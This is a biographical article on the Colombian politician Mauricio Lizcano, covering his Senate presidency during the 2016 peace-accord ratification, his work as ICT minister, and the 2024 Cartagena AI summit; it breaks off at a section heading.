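# Mauricio Lizcano: Colombian senator, presidential administrator, ICT minister and presidential candidate

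## From Caldas to the presidency of the Senate, 2006–2022

Óscar Mauricio Lizcano Arango, born in Medellín on 12 August 1976, is a Colombian lawyer and politician whose electoral base is Caldas, a department in the country's coffee region. He sat in the House of Representatives from 2006 to 2010 and in the Senate from 2010 to 2018. He was president of the Senate from July 2016 to July 2017, and Congress ratified the peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas during his term. Under President Gustavo Petro, he directed the Administrative Department of the Presidency (DAPRE) from August 2022 and was Minister of Information Technologies and Communications from May 2023 to January 2025. He ran for president in May 2026.

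DAPRE runs the president's staff, budget and internal administration. The ministry, MinTIC for short, is responsible for telecoms, spectrum, connectivity and digital policy.

Each department elects its own House members, with two fixed seats plus more for every 375,000 inhabitants, according to *El libro blanco de los candidatos al Congreso por Caldas*, a voters' guide to the 2022 election by Arango Gutiérrez, Salgado Villaraga and colleagues. Caldas has five seats. Senators run in a single nationwide constituency and have no formal obligation to any region, so when Lizcano moved from the House to the Senate in 2010, he had to compete across 32 departments and Bogotá.

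### A seat in Caldas

Mauricio Lizcano's father, the Conservative Óscar Tulio Lizcano, was a congressman for Caldas when the FARC kidnapped him in August 2000. In the 2002 House election, while still captive, he received 7,230 votes in Caldas, about 2 per cent of the total, and did not win a seat. He escaped in October 2008 with the help of one of his guards.

Mauricio Lizcano had a law degree from Del Rosario University and had been transit secretary of Manizales, the capital of Caldas, in the early 2000s. His time in that post led to a criminal case against him for improper interest in the award of contracts. A contractor had told a city watchdog in 2003 that a man claiming to act for Lizcano had asked him for a million pesos over a road-marking job. The contractor later retracted this, and in May 2007 the Supreme Court closed the case without charges. Corte Suprema de Justicia's *Proceso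 No 27006* (2007) found no evidence that Lizcano had taken part and held that the remaining doubt had to count in his favour. For the 2006 election he left the family's Conservative tradition and joined the Party of the U, then a new party for supporters of President Álvaro Uribe.

*La cartografía electoral del departamento de Caldas* (Rodriguez Rodriguez and Olarte Osório, 2008) gives the full count for the department's five House seats. Caldas cast 255,637 valid votes, or 51,127 per seat, and a list needed half that number to qualify. Three lists qualified. The electoral authority then calculated the number of votes required for each seat, the *cifra repartidora*, which came to 27,531. The Party of the U won two seats with 80,497 votes, the Liberals won two with 63,338, and the National Salvation Movement had exactly enough for one. Voters could also mark a name on their chosen list, and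 the two candidates with the most marks took the party's two seats.

Lizcano came first on his list with 21,850 votes, about 1,100 more than Jaime Alonso Zuluaga, who took the other seat. Only the Liberal Dixon Ferney Tapasco won more personal votes in the department. Lizcano's vote was three times his father's four years earlier, but barely more than a quarter of the list's total, so the party's popularity in Caldas presumably helped him a good deal.

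In January 2009 the Supreme Court, which has jurisdiction over sitting members of Congress, opened a preliminary inquiry into Lizcano on a separate matter, the suspicion that paramilitary groups had put money into a 2002 campaign of his. Alsema (2009) reported in *Son of Oscar Lizcano investigated for parapolitics* that the court acted on complaints about the campaign's financing. ("Parapolitics" is the Colombian name for the scandal over politicians' ties to paramilitaries.) A search turned up no charge, ruling or order closing the inquiry, and no reply from Lizcano.

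He won a Senate seat in 2010 and kept it in 2014. Lizcano, a former transit secretary, co-sponsored a 2015 bill with three other senators that would have required an official opinion before anyone installed or operated automatic traffic cameras. The bill was still waiting for its second debate in November 2016, when Lizcano was in charge of the Senate's agenda.

### What the president of the Senate controls

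Colombia's Congress opens its year on 20 July, Independence Day, and elects its new presidents the same day (Diario La Región, *Santos firmar la paz con las FARC es la victoria de Colombia*, 2016). At the opening of the session in which Lizcano became president of the Senate, President Juan Manuel Santos thanked the legislators for being the "Congress of Peace", a name he had given them two years before (Santos, *Adiós a la guerra, ¡SÍ a la paz!*, 2016). Lizcano belonged to the Party of the U, which Santos now led. Uribe, whose supporters had filled the party in 2006, sat in the Senate as head of the main opposition party, the Centro Democrático, as La Patria reported in *Así será el Congreso hasta 2018* when that Congress first met.

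The president of the Senate has limited power. He sets the order of business with two vice-presidents, gives senators the floor, fixes their speaking time, closes the sitting and summons the next one, but he has only one of the 102 votes. The government was responsible for negotiating with the FARC, filing the bills that followed and calling Congress into extra sessions, and the majority decided whether to pass the bills.

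Some of what happened during Lizcano's year as president of the Senate would probably have happened under anyone. The Senate elected Fernando Carrillo inspector general with 92 votes on 27 October 2016, according to El Palpitar's *Fernando Carrillo, nuevo Procurador General de la Nación* (2016). In March 2017 both chambers chose Óscar Naranjo, a retired police general, as vice-president after Germán Vargas Lleras left the post. The vote followed an argument over whether the law reserved the job for Vargas Lleras's party, and La Patria's *Naranjo maduró su ingreso al gobierno Santos* gives the count as 168 in favour, 14 blank and 7 void. The ratification of the peace agreement is a better test of how Lizcano used his position.

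### The lost plebiscite and the case for Congress

On 2 October 2016, Colombians rejected in a popular vote the agreement that the government and the FARC had negotiated to end a 52-year war. The two sides revised the agreement, and the new version then needed approval either from Congress or in a second popular vote.

Before the government had announced a decision, Lizcano told the news site El Palpitar that the place to ratify a new agreement "must be the Congress of the Republic", because the best-known leaders of both the Yes and No sides sat there. He also argued that paying for another vote would be unwise while public finances were in a delicate state. He said Congress would work in extra sessions through the end of the year and into the next, on both the tax reform and peace, and that the amnesty law was the most urgent item. His party colleague Hernán Penagos, a member of the House,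 added that ratification had only political effects, since the legal effects would come from the laws that carried out the agreement.

Opponents such as the former inspector general Alejandro Ordóñez wanted a new plebiscite, but El Palpitar expected the government to choose Congress, where it had a majority.

Santos and the FARC signed the revised text at the Teatro Colón in Bogotá on 24 November, and the Senate met the same day. According to the minutes in Gaceta del Congreso's *Acta número 40 de la Sesión Ordinaria* (2017), the printed agenda put five bills ahead of senators' own motions, but Lizcano, as chair, began with the motions. He announced that the pro-agreement bloc would present one and that the party spokesmen would then speak. As the opposition, the Centro Democrático would get two speakers and twice as much time as any other party. When ministers and their aides made too much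 noise, the chair had the police remove the aides.

Senator Luis Fernando Velasco defended the motion, which called the interior minister to a debate on 29 November and invited the government's negotiators and speakers from the Yes and No campaigns. Senators would then vote on whether the government's explanations satisfied them and whether the Senate took "the political decision" to ratify. According to the agenda for that day (Senado de la República, 2016), the Senate's board, made up of Lizcano and his two vice-presidents, would set the rules of the debate and choose a balanced number of Yes and No speakers.

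Velasco relied on two ordinary legal provisions. Article 189 of the constitution requires the president to report any peace agreement to Congress immediately, and article 244 of the law on congressional procedure lets members summon ministers to discuss a public policy. The argument was that peace was a government policy, so Congress could decide whether to back it. Opposition senator Jaime Amín called this route openly unconstitutional, and his colleague Alfredo Ramos asked for a minute's silence for Colombian democracy.

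The debate on 29 November lasted more than twelve hours. Telesur's account, republished by IHU (2016), lists the chief negotiator Humberto de la Calle, leaders of the Yes and No campaigns, victims and youth groups among the speakers. The Centro Democrático then walked out before the vote, and the motion passed by 75 to 0. Lizcano shouted "Long live peace, long live Colombia" as he closed the session, according to Ahram Online's *Colombia peace accord wins Senate approval* (2016). The House approved the accord the next day by 130 to 0. The Senate's 75 votes came from a full membership of 102, according to Sur's *Refrendado el acuerdo de paz en el Congreso*, though some headlines called the result "unanimous".

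### Did Congress bypass the voters?

Ramos made the objection most fully a few weeks later, in a statement dated 8 February 2017 in Gaceta del Congreso's *Acta número 57 de la sesión extraordinaria* (2017). He refused to take part in any of the laws that followed from the agreement. He argued that ratification by Congress was illegitimate because the people were the highest authority and 6,438,552 of them had voted No. He also called it unconstitutional, because no article gave Congress the power to ratify such agreements, and illegal, because only the government could make public policy. He added that nobody on the No side had ever proposed Congress as the solution.

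Lizcano's point about who sat in Congress partly answers this objection. The No side could still be heard, since Uribe had a seat and his party had extra time in the debate that set up the vote. But Ramos thought the plebiscite had given voters the last word, and a guaranteed hearing in Congress fell short of that. The walkout made the difference clear, because the leaders whose presence was supposed to give the vote its authority took no part in it. The cost argument is weaker still, as it favors Congress only if Congress was entitled to decide.

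The words "popular ratification" were important to the dispute. They appeared in Legislative Act 01 of 2016, the constitutional amendment that established the shortened procedure for peace laws, so Penagos's view that ratification was purely political seems to give the legal requirement too little weight. By Ramos's own account, the Constitutional Court had accepted that other acts could follow a popular vote, provided they respected, interpreted and developed its result. If that is right, the main question is whether the revised text really answered the No vote.

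De la Calle told the House that the new text included 57 of the opposition's 60 proposed changes, as Notife's *Colombia* reported. The No campaign had already dismissed it as a "mere retouch" (UPI, 2016). Counting changes can't settle the disagreement, because three refusals on the points people cared about most could outweigh 57 concessions elsewhere. A second plebiscite would have directly tested whether voters thought the changes were enough. It might also have defeated the agreement, which presumably concerned the government as much as the expense did.

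### The fast track

The fast track cut the time that both bills and constitutional amendments needed to pass through the two chambers. It lasted a year, to the end of November 2017, so Lizcano presided over roughly the first two thirds of it. La Patria credits the interior minister, Juan Fernando Cristo, with leading the initial agenda, and lists these among the results of the first phase:

- a pardon law, passed in about a month, which was essential for the FARC to demobilise and excluded crimes against humanity and serious war crimes
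- separate legal treatment for members of the security forces who had committed crimes in the conflict
- the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the court system for former guerrillas, state agents and others involved in the war
- six spokespeople for the FARC's side in Congress, with a voice and no vote
- recognition of the FARC as a party, with five seats in each chamber for two terms
- an amendment barring the next three governments from reforming the agreement
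- a statute of rights for opposition parties

La Patria also dates to this period an amendment that redirected mining and oil royalties, with at least a trillion pesos for rural roads and money for peace over 20 years. Lizcano's successor, Efraín Cepeda, took over on 20 July 2017, and an agenda in Gaceta del Congreso (2017) shows that the reconciled text, which settled the differences between the two chambers' versions, was still awaiting a vote that August.

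The second phase went less well. Congress passed the statutory law for the Special Jurisdiction and an amendment on the state's monopoly of arms. But the political reform failed in the Senate, and the plan for 16 House seats for conflict zones was left in a legal dispute over whether 50 votes were enough. Bills on the award of public land, the land registry and small growers of illicit crops also failed. The contrast is weak grounds for judging the two presidents, because the first phase covered the matters without which the FARC would not have disarmed, while the harder questions about land and electoral politics came late, with an election approaching.

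Even when his presidency of the Senate was going well, Lizcano could not ensure that enough senators attended to hold a vote. He called an extraordinary session for 8 February 2017 to vote on a bill to implement part of the fast-track amendment. The first vice-president, Daira Galvis, opened it, and senators spent most of an hour on statements, many of them about Odebrecht, the Brazilian construction company then at the centre of a bribery scandal. When a senator asked for a count, 35 had registered, about a third of the chamber, and Galvis closed the session without a vote.

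Lizcano therefore contributed to the peace laws mainly through scheduling and procedure, with some public advocacy. This work had some value because there was a one-year deadline. The government supplied the bills, and a coalition that Santos had built supplied the votes.

### Out of Congress, and out of the party

Lizcano did not run in 2018. He put his support in Caldas behind Juan Felipe Lemos, a politician from neighbouring Antioquia, who won a Senate seat. Arango Gutiérrez and colleagues consider Lemos effectively an extra senator for the coffee region. Óscar Tulio Lizcano returned to the House for Caldas the same year, and the family kept its influence in the department while Mauricio held no elected office.

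Lizcano's official biographies list two American master's degrees, an MBA from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a master's from Harvard. His speaker's page for MWC Barcelona, a telecoms trade fair, lists the Harvard degree as public administration, while Asia School of Business' *Mauricio Lizcano Arango* lists it as public policy. Both also include a Colombian specialisation in management, government and public affairs, taught in association with Columbia University.

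In April 2021 he resigned from the Party of the U after 15 years. He then promoted a new movement, Gente en Movimiento ("People in Motion"), which later lost its legal status in the courts. In the March 2022 election it won one of the five House seats for Caldas, which went to Wilder Escobar. La Silla Vacía's *Wilder Iberson Escobar Ortiz* traces his ties to the Lizcanos back to 2012, when he became mayor of Samaná, a town in the east of the department. He went on to manage Empocaldas, the department's main public utility, with Lizcano's backing. The new movement thus relied on an old local network. One seat was a fair result for its first election, though the Party of the U had won two in 2006.

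Lizcano's move to Petro's side is easier to document than how it came about. He had entered Congress with a party of Uribe's supporters and presided over the Senate for Santos's supporters, whereas Petro came from the left. By August 2022 the new president had appointed him to run DAPRE, and in the House Escobar backed the government's social reforms.

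## Running Petro's office and the ICT ministry, 2022–2025

Petro won the presidency in June 2022 at his third attempt, but his coalition, the Pacto Histórico, took only 20 of the 108 seats in the new Senate. Zuleta Salazar (2022), in *La gobernabilidad de la presidencia de Gustavo Petro frente al Congreso*, estimates his likely support there at about 40 senators, including those from small allied parties. The Liberals' 14 senators would have brought him to about half the seats, but at least two of them were known to oppose him. Petro therefore needed the traditional parties to pass the tax and health care reforms he wanted.

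Lizcano had joined Petro before the election. According to Zuleta Salazar, senators Roy Barreras and Armando Benedetti put Petro in contact with former president Santos's circle, and Lizcano and Alfonso Prada joined him from that group. After Petro won, Lizcano was one of four delegates who dealt with Iván Duque's outgoing government during the handover.

Lizcano could offer contacts and a good knowledge of how Congress works, but few votes, since his movement had one seat in the House. This probably made DAPRE a sensible place for him, because the job was close to the president and was not a ministry that a party could claim in return for its support.

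### A smaller presidency

Lizcano's main project at DAPRE was a reorganisation, which he announced on 12 October 2022 after two months of work. Presidencia de la República's *Esta es la Presidencia más eficiente, pequeña y austera* (2022) describes the changes. The presidency had 12 advisory offices when Petro arrived, and Lizcano planned to keep four: human rights, the regions, the peace commissioner and a new office for reconciliation. He also replaced the chief of cabinet with a head of the president's office, arguing that the president was his own chief of cabinet. The 225 employees who earned less than twice the minimum wage, including secretaries and domestic staff, would get a 10 per cent pay rise.

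He promised savings of 23 billion pesos in 2022 and more than 83 billion in 2023. These were forecasts, and the plan still had to go to the finance ministry and the civil service department. Savings on running costs came to only 46 billion pesos over the whole four-year term, so most of the 83 billion for 2023 had to come from the investment budget, which pays for programmes. The work of several offices also continued, so the state as a whole shrank by less than the presidency's drop from 12 to four suggests. The women's office moved temporarily to the vice-presidency and the youth office stayed where it was, both until a planned equality ministry could absorb them, while the family welfare institute took over the work of the children's office.

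Lizcano's part in the government's dealings with Congress is less clear. Zuleta Salazar credits Prada and Barreras with the bargaining over the reforms, so Lizcano seems to have helped build the alliance and then mostly run Petro's office.

### The cabinet change of April 2023

That alliance rested partly on jobs. In August 2022 Petro had offered the ICT ministry to the Party of the U to secure its support in Congress. The party's minister was Sandra Urrutia, a telecoms lawyer who had worked for the sector's regulator, Telefónica Colombia and the comptroller general. By early 2023 the Liberal leader César Gaviria was opposing the health reform. On 26 April Petro announced the departure of seven ministers, including Urrutia. Lizcano, a generalist who had left the Party of the U two years earlier, replaced her on 1 May.

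The trade press took this calmly. BNamericas' *Colombia gets a new ICT minister* listed the work ahead of him, mainly spectrum renewals and the 5G tender, and credited him with more than 23 years in management positions in public entities. That count is generous, since he had spent 12 of those years as a legislator and held no elected office for another four. Lizcano did not claim to be an engineer. "We are here to execute and make things happen," he said at his swearing-in, according to Convergencia Latina's *Mauricio Lizcano was sworn in as head of Mintic* (2023).

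His political background helped him more visibly in Congress. When he appeared before the Senate's Sixth Committee, which covers communications, on 24 May, its chairman Carlos Andrés Trujillo promised him unconditional support, according to the minutes in Gaceta del Congreso (2023). Trujillo was the Conservative who had brought his party over to the government. Senator Esteban Quintero asked Lizcano to teach his fellow ministers to respect the committee, because the science minister had not turned up the day before. The senators were welcoming a former colleague, so their reception is little evidence of how the telecoms industry rated him.

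### The programme he took to Congress

Lizcano told the committee that he had inherited good planning but slow spending. The ministry had used about 62 per cent of its budget, mostly on running costs and on transfers required by various laws, such as those to the public broadcaster. These obligations came to almost a trillion pesos. The projects that a minister could choose were behind. He said he would not start over halfway through the year.

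Lizcano had three priorities: connectivity, regional innovation ecosystems and digital education. By ecosystems he meant groups of local government, companies, universities, entrepreneurs and investors. He thought Colombia's earlier attempts to bring together the first three had produced poor results because entrepreneurs and investors were missing. The resulting programme was fairly modest. In 2024 the ministry spent over 50 billion pesos on it, supported more than 700 companies and entrepreneurial teams and trained about 11,000 people, according to MinTIC's *Principales resultados y/o iniciativas*, a summary of the Petro government's work up to 2026.

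The other two priorities had larger targets. The later figures in the table are also from that summary.

| Item | Aim in 2023 | Where the aim came from | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes with internet | From about 60% to 80% | National Development Plan | 73.9% in 2025 |
| 5G | Auction before the end of 2023 | Urrutia's timetable | 3,063 base stations in 184 municipalities |
| Digital skills | One million people trained | Lizcano's 2023 programme | 1,020,181 trained |
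| Computers | One for every child in a state school, over time | Lizcano's proposal | 156,546 delivered |

BNamericas had given the connectivity goal as 85 per cent when he took office. The figure he used with senators was 80.

### Connecting villages and schools

Lizcano distrusted the 60 per cent starting figure. He told the senators that it included anyone with a mobile phone and a few apps. Four in five mobile plans were prepaid, he said, so many customers had a few gigabytes that lasted a day or two. For the rest of the month, he said, they had only WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram, which the operators provided free, and nobody could study properly with just those.

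Between 2022 and 2025 the share of rural homes with internet rose from 32.2 to 56.9 per cent, and the gap with the cities narrowed by 13 percentage points. These figures come from a survey by DANE, the national statistics office, not from the ministry. But MinTIC also reports that 97.5 per cent of internet users go online by phone, and that a basic plan can cost the poorest households about a tenth of their monthly spending. Some of the new connections may well be the kind that Lizcano had dismissed. He was minister for only 21 months of the period, and the totals do not separate his work from that of his predecessor and successor.

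His own contribution is easier to see in the plan for the Pacific coast, the region he considered worst served. On his first day he agreed with ISA, a mostly state-owned company, that its subsidiary InterNexa would present a plan by 5 June for a network from Urabá down to Nariño. The plan had to cover the "last mile" to users' homes as well as a trunk cable, and include small internet providers, community operators and local utilities. The ministry later reported more than 4,800 km of new fibre after six years of stagnation, with new trunk lines in Chocó and Cauca, but did not say how much of it InterNexa built.

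The community operators remained small. The government set up 413 local internet boards that served just over 22,000 homes, about 53 each, while 3.5 million homes gained a connection overall. A 2024 decree created a single national procedure for building networks, which may matter more in the long run because it cuts paperwork for every operator.

The older parts of the network are a weak point. MinTIC's slides for Lizcano's 2023 programme included strengthening the trunk networks through the obligations of two operators, Azteca and Andired. In October 2026 the comptroller general warned that Azteca's financial problems could cut off service in about 788 municipalities, according to Radio Santa Fe's *Contraloría alerta sobre riesgo de incumplimiento de proyecto de conectividad TIC* (2026). The contract involves more than 434 billion pesos of public money. Lizcano did not create the dependence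 on Azteca, which continued despite the expansion of these years.

By the ministry's count, schools gained the most. The number of connected rural schools rose 4.5 times in three years to 19,544, from an implied 4,300 or so. The ministry did much less well at supplying computers. Lizcano told senators that 8 million of the 9.3 million pupils in state schools had no access to one. He said head teachers often locked the machines away because they feared an investigation if one broke. He had therefore put an article into the National Development Plan, the government's four-year programme, allowing the state to give computers directly to pupils to take home. He admitted that this government would not reach every child. The 156,546 computers it delivered would cover about 2 per cent of the 8 million, even if every one had gone to a pupil.

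The ministry reports investing 3.3 trillion pesos in connectivity between 2023 and 2026. That period includes more than a year after Lizcano left, so the total cannot be treated as his budget.

### The 5G auction

The state licenses radio frequencies, or spectrum, to mobile operators for long periods. Urrutia had already drawn up a timetable for the 5G auction and arranged for an international adviser. Lizcano kept both. He said a foreign adviser was necessary because any Colombian expert would have worked at some point for Claro, Movistar or Tigo, the main operators.

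Lizcano added a steering group to advise him on the award. Its members were Lizcano himself, the presidential adviser on digital transformation, the deputy minister for connectivity and an outside lawyer. Under it, separate committees worked on coverage duties, the indexing of payments and financial guarantees, and no one could sit on more than one. The National Spectrum Agency would value the frequencies. He also invited the International Telecommunication Union to observe, and asked the inspector general and the comptroller to take part.

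Lizcano thought the main danger in an auction was badly set terms rather than bribery, since the highest bidder wins. Nobody bids if the price is too high, and the state loses money if it is too low. The state also has to decide how much of the price to take in cash and how much in *obligaciones de hacer*, duties to build networks in places where operators would not otherwise go.

Congress had just raised the limit on how much of a licence fee operators could cover by building networks from 60 to 90 per cent, which cut the minimum cash share from 40 to 10 per cent. Lizcano said this would let Colombia make an enormous leap in connectivity "without spending a peso of the public budget". Senator Soledad Tamayo pointed out that it could leave the ICT fund, which receives the cash and pays for universal access, short of money. The state would still be paying for the networks with the revenue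 it gave up, and whether this is a good deal depends on how well it prices the work and checks that operators do it. The argument for Lizcano's side is that duties written into a licence are harder to divert to other purposes than money in a fund.

Lizcano met the deadline by holding the auction in December 2023. The municipalities with a 5G base station are home to 70.1 per cent of the population, and there were 9.26 million mobile 5G connections, 18.6 per cent of the total. The share of people who can get a signal must be lower than 70.1 per cent, because one station does not cover a whole municipality. The pattern also fits Lizcano's remark that the market connects the places where it can make money. The base stations are therefore of little use in judging the duty to build in remote areas, the part of the auction he cared about most.

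### A million people with digital skills

The training target was Lizcano's most ambitious, and the government met it. In May 2023 he planned to give 100 billion pesos to SENA, the state's vocational training service, to prepare instructors to teach programming in state schools. He also planned an open online platform for anyone who wanted to learn. From 2024, 100,000 young people from poor neighbourhoods would attend eight-month courses in programming, basic English and soft skills. They would not need a school-leaving certificate.

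His model was Campuslands, a private project in Bucaramanga. He said companies there paid 18 million pesos for each trainee and everyone finished with a job. He told the senators that people who learned something in this field would have work for at least the next 20 years.

The slides for his programme promised "high-quality" training to improve employability. The figure of 1,020,181 counts people trained by the ministry and SENA together, but it does not show how long the courses lasted or how many people found work afterwards. A 2025 study by the ministry and the software industry association still found about 120,000 unfilled digital jobs. If even an eighth of the people trained had gained the skills employers wanted, they could in principle have filled all of these jobs. This suggests that much of the training was fairly basic, although other factors, such as where the jobs are and how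 much experience they require, could also explain the vacancies.

### The Asoandes contract

In 2024, under Lizcano, MinTIC awarded contracts for digital-skills bootcamps nationwide through a tender worth 328 billion pesos (about 100 million dollars at the September 2026 exchange rate). Contract 1518 went to Asoandes, an association in Bucaramanga, for courses in Santander, Norte de Santander and Arauca. The subjects included programming, artificial intelligence, data analysis and cybersecurity, according to *Alberto Donadio denuncia millonario contrato que el MinTIC entregó* (Donadio, 2026). The journalist's earlier report, *Las dudas que deja un contrato de $38.000 millones del MinTIC* (2026), put the contract's price at 38.7 billion pesos for more than 8,900 trainees.

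Alberto Donadio set out his case against the award in an opinion column, Semana's *Mauricio Lizcano debe responder* (2026). These are a columnist's allegations:

- The ministry chose Asoandes over the two main universities in Bucaramanga, the UIS and the Unab.
- The Unab's rector had complained that Asoandes was behind with its payroll contributions, and the award went ahead anyway.
- To prove its experience, Asoandes relied on a contract with a computer maintenance company in Barranquilla, and the file contains no evidence that anyone carried out or paid for the work.
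- Asoandes described that contract as a subcontract of a large 2019 contract with Prosperidad Social, the state's social welfare agency. The agency told Donadio that there had been no subcontracts.
- The 2019 contract, for taking food to Chocó, had gone to the daughter of the association's director. The daughter is now its president.

The point about experience is the most serious. Prosperidad Social's answer does not quite prove that the document was false, because a contractor could have hired another company without telling the agency. But the ministry could have asked for invoices or proof of payment, and Donadio alleges that nobody checked. He compares this with the Centros Poblados scandal under President Duque, in which the same ministry accepted a false bank guarantee for a school-internet contract and the minister, Karen Abudinen, resigned.

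Donadio's other points are weaker. The rector runs one of the universities that Donadio thinks should have had the work, so he was hardly a neutral witness, although arrears are easy to verify. Donadio also asks why a left-wing government did not restrict the tender to public universities, but that would have excluded the Unab, which is private. The price, about 4.3 million pesos per trainee, does not look obviously excessive either. It is roughly a quarter of what Lizcano said companies paid at Campuslands, though these courses may have been much shorter.

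Donadio's case against Lizcano is that the ministry failed to check a bidder's papers, three years after a scandal that should have taught it to do so. He does not accuse Lizcano of taking money or of choosing Asoandes himself. The column includes no reply from Lizcano, the ministry or Asoandes, and mentions no official inquiry into the contract. The allegation remains unresolved until the ministry or an oversight body explains how the association's experience was verified.

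### Leaving the ministry

By 2024 artificial intelligence had become Lizcano's main public theme, and the ministry was planning an AI faculty in Manizales, his political home. He left office on 27 January 2025, presumably in part to have time to campaign. He stood in the presidential election about 16 months later.

Julián Molina succeeded Lizcano as ICT minister. According to the minutes of the May 2023 committee session, an adviser of the same name asked for time to present the ministry's handover report. If this was the same man, Petro appointed someone from Lizcano's team who had known its programmes from the start.

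## Artificial intelligence as a minister's cause, 2023–2025

President Duque's government approved a national policy on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2019, before Lizcano became a minister, as part of a broader plan for Colombia's digital transformation. At first Lizcano treated AI mainly as a way to make the state more efficient. In October 2023 he offered public bodies and companies the government's help with going digital, and the ministry was already meeting on the subject with the offices that audit local spending (MinTIC, 2023). In September 2024 he proposed to those auditors an AI model that would check public spending, which the big technology companies would help develop, according to MinTIC's *Ministerio TIC propone la creación de un modelo de inteligencia artificial* (2024).

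By then he had hosted a regional summit, promised dozens of training centres and helped set up a university faculty in Manizales. He played a much smaller part in the strategy behind these efforts.

### Who wrote the policy

The AI roadmap came from the science ministry, MinCiencias. Science minister Yesenia Olaya presented it on 12 February 2024, according to the ministry's *Colombia ya cuenta con una Hoja de Ruta en Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). It covered ethics and governance, education and research, data, new industries, and privacy and defence. In the roadmap, MinCiencias credits a team of four from its technology directorate. MinTIC appears only in a list of 12 bodies that commented on the text, five of them departments of the science ministry. In addition, 73 people answered a public consultation.

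Lizcano's ministry had a larger role in the next step. Olaya said the two ministries would ask the national planning department (DNP) to help turn the roadmap into a CONPES document, a national policy that assigns tasks and money to ministries. She wanted the government to approve it by August 2024. DNP's draft of 6 August, *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), lists DNP, MinTIC and the science ministry as joint authors on its cover.

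The government approved the policy, CONPES 4144, on 14 February 2025, six months late and 18 days after Lizcano had left. Yeimi Carina Murcia, who had run one of his directorates, was acting ICT minister. CONPES's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) contains 106 actions up to 2030, at an estimated cost of 479 billion pesos:

| Objective | Billion pesos |
|---|---|
| Data and infrastructure | 284.1 |
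| Use of AI by government, companies and regions | 157.1 |
| Skills | 18.5 |
| Research and innovation | 11.2 |
| Preventing and reducing risks | 7.8 |
| Ethics and governance | 0.6 |

The last figure looks worse than it is, because writing rules costs far less than building data centres. The closing recommendations gave MinTIC 11 tasks and the science ministry six. MinTIC's tasks included a national strategy for computing power, regional data centres and AI training for the public. These are close to what Lizcano had been promoting, so his ministry probably influenced the final policy much more than the roadmap. DAPRE, his old office, got the job of deciding how the state would govern AI.

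### The Cartagena summit

The summit of 6–9 August 2024 was much more clearly Lizcano's. His ministry organised it in two parts, starting with a national meeting on 6 August that drew 400 people from government, business and universities, according to MinTIC's *Memorias Cumbre Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). Four panels discussed innovation, education, connectivity and regulation. The participants thought that Colombian companies and public bodies still used AI so little that regulators had to consider how rules could hold back innovation. Some panellists suggested a specialised regulator for new technologies.

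The ministry had announced in July that the conclusions would form the basis of Colombia's position at the ministerial summit (MinTIC, 2024). The ministers met only two days after the national meeting, so it can't have changed the regional text much.

Attendance counts for the second part vary. A Forbes Centroamérica report, reposted as Central Law's *Latin America Must Lead in AI Implementation and Development*, gives 22 ministers and nine deputy ministers from 19 countries. CAF, the regional development bank, which supported the event, counted 300 guests, including 22 ministers, but only 15 countries. Seventeen countries joined the declaration. MinTIC's programme, *Cumbre Ministerial Latinoamericana y del Caribe por la Inteligencia Artificial*, lists speakers from Mexico, Venezuela and Trinidad and Tobago, but those countries did not join it. Mexico's absence matters most because it is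 the region's second-largest economy. The programme also lists speakers from the US State Department, the European Union, UNESCO and OpenAI.

Lizcano opened the summit on 8 August. He called AI the most disruptive technology in human history because it can create languages, and predicted that people would one day find it very hard to tell a machine from a human. His main argument was that Latin America should "move from being solely consumers of technology to becoming producers of it", and that its countries should act as a bloc instead of waiting for rich countries to decide their future. He also asked for ways to finance new technologies and for data sovereignty, roughly a region's control over the data it generates.

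The argument for a bloc works well for international rules, because few of these countries could expect much attention on their own. It works less well for industry, because the same governments compete for investment. Hoy Diario del Magdalena's *Acuerdo latinoamericano sobre inteligencia artificial se firmará en Colombia* described a session that week on Colombia as a destination for AI investment, and Lizcano's own slot was titled "ColombIA as a regional leader in Artificial Intelligence".

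His choice of partners was also in some tension with his wish for Latin America to become a producer of AI. He wanted large technology companies to help build the auditing model, and he launched 10,000 Google scholarships for courses in AI and cybersecurity, which he called the government's two main priorities, according to Diario del Norte's *MinTIC y Google anuncian 10.000 becas para el desarrollo de habilidades digitales*. A country can reasonably learn from foreign companies before it builds its own systems, but building them takes computing power and money, and the summit produced no joint commitment to provide either.

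### What the 17 countries agreed

MinTIC's *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024) has three parts, which match the themes of the summit:

- **Ecosystems (5.1–5.6).** The countries will encourage exchanges on infrastructure, computing capacity and science, as far as national law allows. Under clause 5.5 they will promote the exchange of good practice in building general-purpose models in Spanish and Portuguese, with data that take account of the region's cultures and languages.
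- **Education (5.7–5.10).** They will encourage digital training and share experience of AI courses, certificates, laboratories and centres. Clause 5.10 adds media literacy and critical thinking.
- **Governance (5.11–5.15).** They reaffirm their commitment to rules that respect human rights, including the protection of personal data. Clause 5.13 promises dialogue to reach coordinated positions in international forums. In 5.14 they stress that any global framework should take in the region's circumstances and pay particular attention to gaps in access, talent, data, infrastructure and regulatory capacity.

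The main verbs are "recognise", "reaffirm", "promote" and "encourage". Clause 5.5, which is typical, does not commit anyone to build a Spanish or Portuguese model, and a government could probably comply by sending an official to a seminar. None of the first 14 clauses has a budget, a deadline or a means of enforcement, and none mentions data sovereignty or a regional fund. Clause 5.13 comes closest to the bloc that Lizcano wanted, but in it the countries promised only to discuss common positions.

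The declaration was presumably worded vaguely so that many countries would sign it. Argentina under Javier Milei and communist Cuba both joined, though Cuba entered a reservation to the paragraph thanking international organisations, because some of them do not represent every country in the region. Lizcano also had little time to negotiate at the summit. Another version of the programme from MinTIC scheduled him to lead the adoption of the declaration at 9.15 on the second morning, so officials must have settled most of the text beforehand.

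Cartagena added to a process that other governments had started. Chile hosted the first ministerial summit on the ethics of AI in Santiago in October 2023, which produced the Santiago Declaration, and a regional working group followed. Uruguay was due to host the second summit and work on a regional roadmap. The Cartagena signatories accepted in clause 5.12 that the Montevideo summit would consolidate the earlier efforts. Ministers met there on 3–4 October 2024, eight weeks after Cartagena, and adopted the *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024), which puts human rights, democracy and the rule of law at the start of a regional approach to governance.

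Lizcano's summit therefore added education and industrial development to a discussion that had begun with ethics. The OECD (2026) added the declaration to its catalogue of AI policies as a regional agreement in July 2026, but that is little evidence that any government acted on it.

### A law founded on innovation

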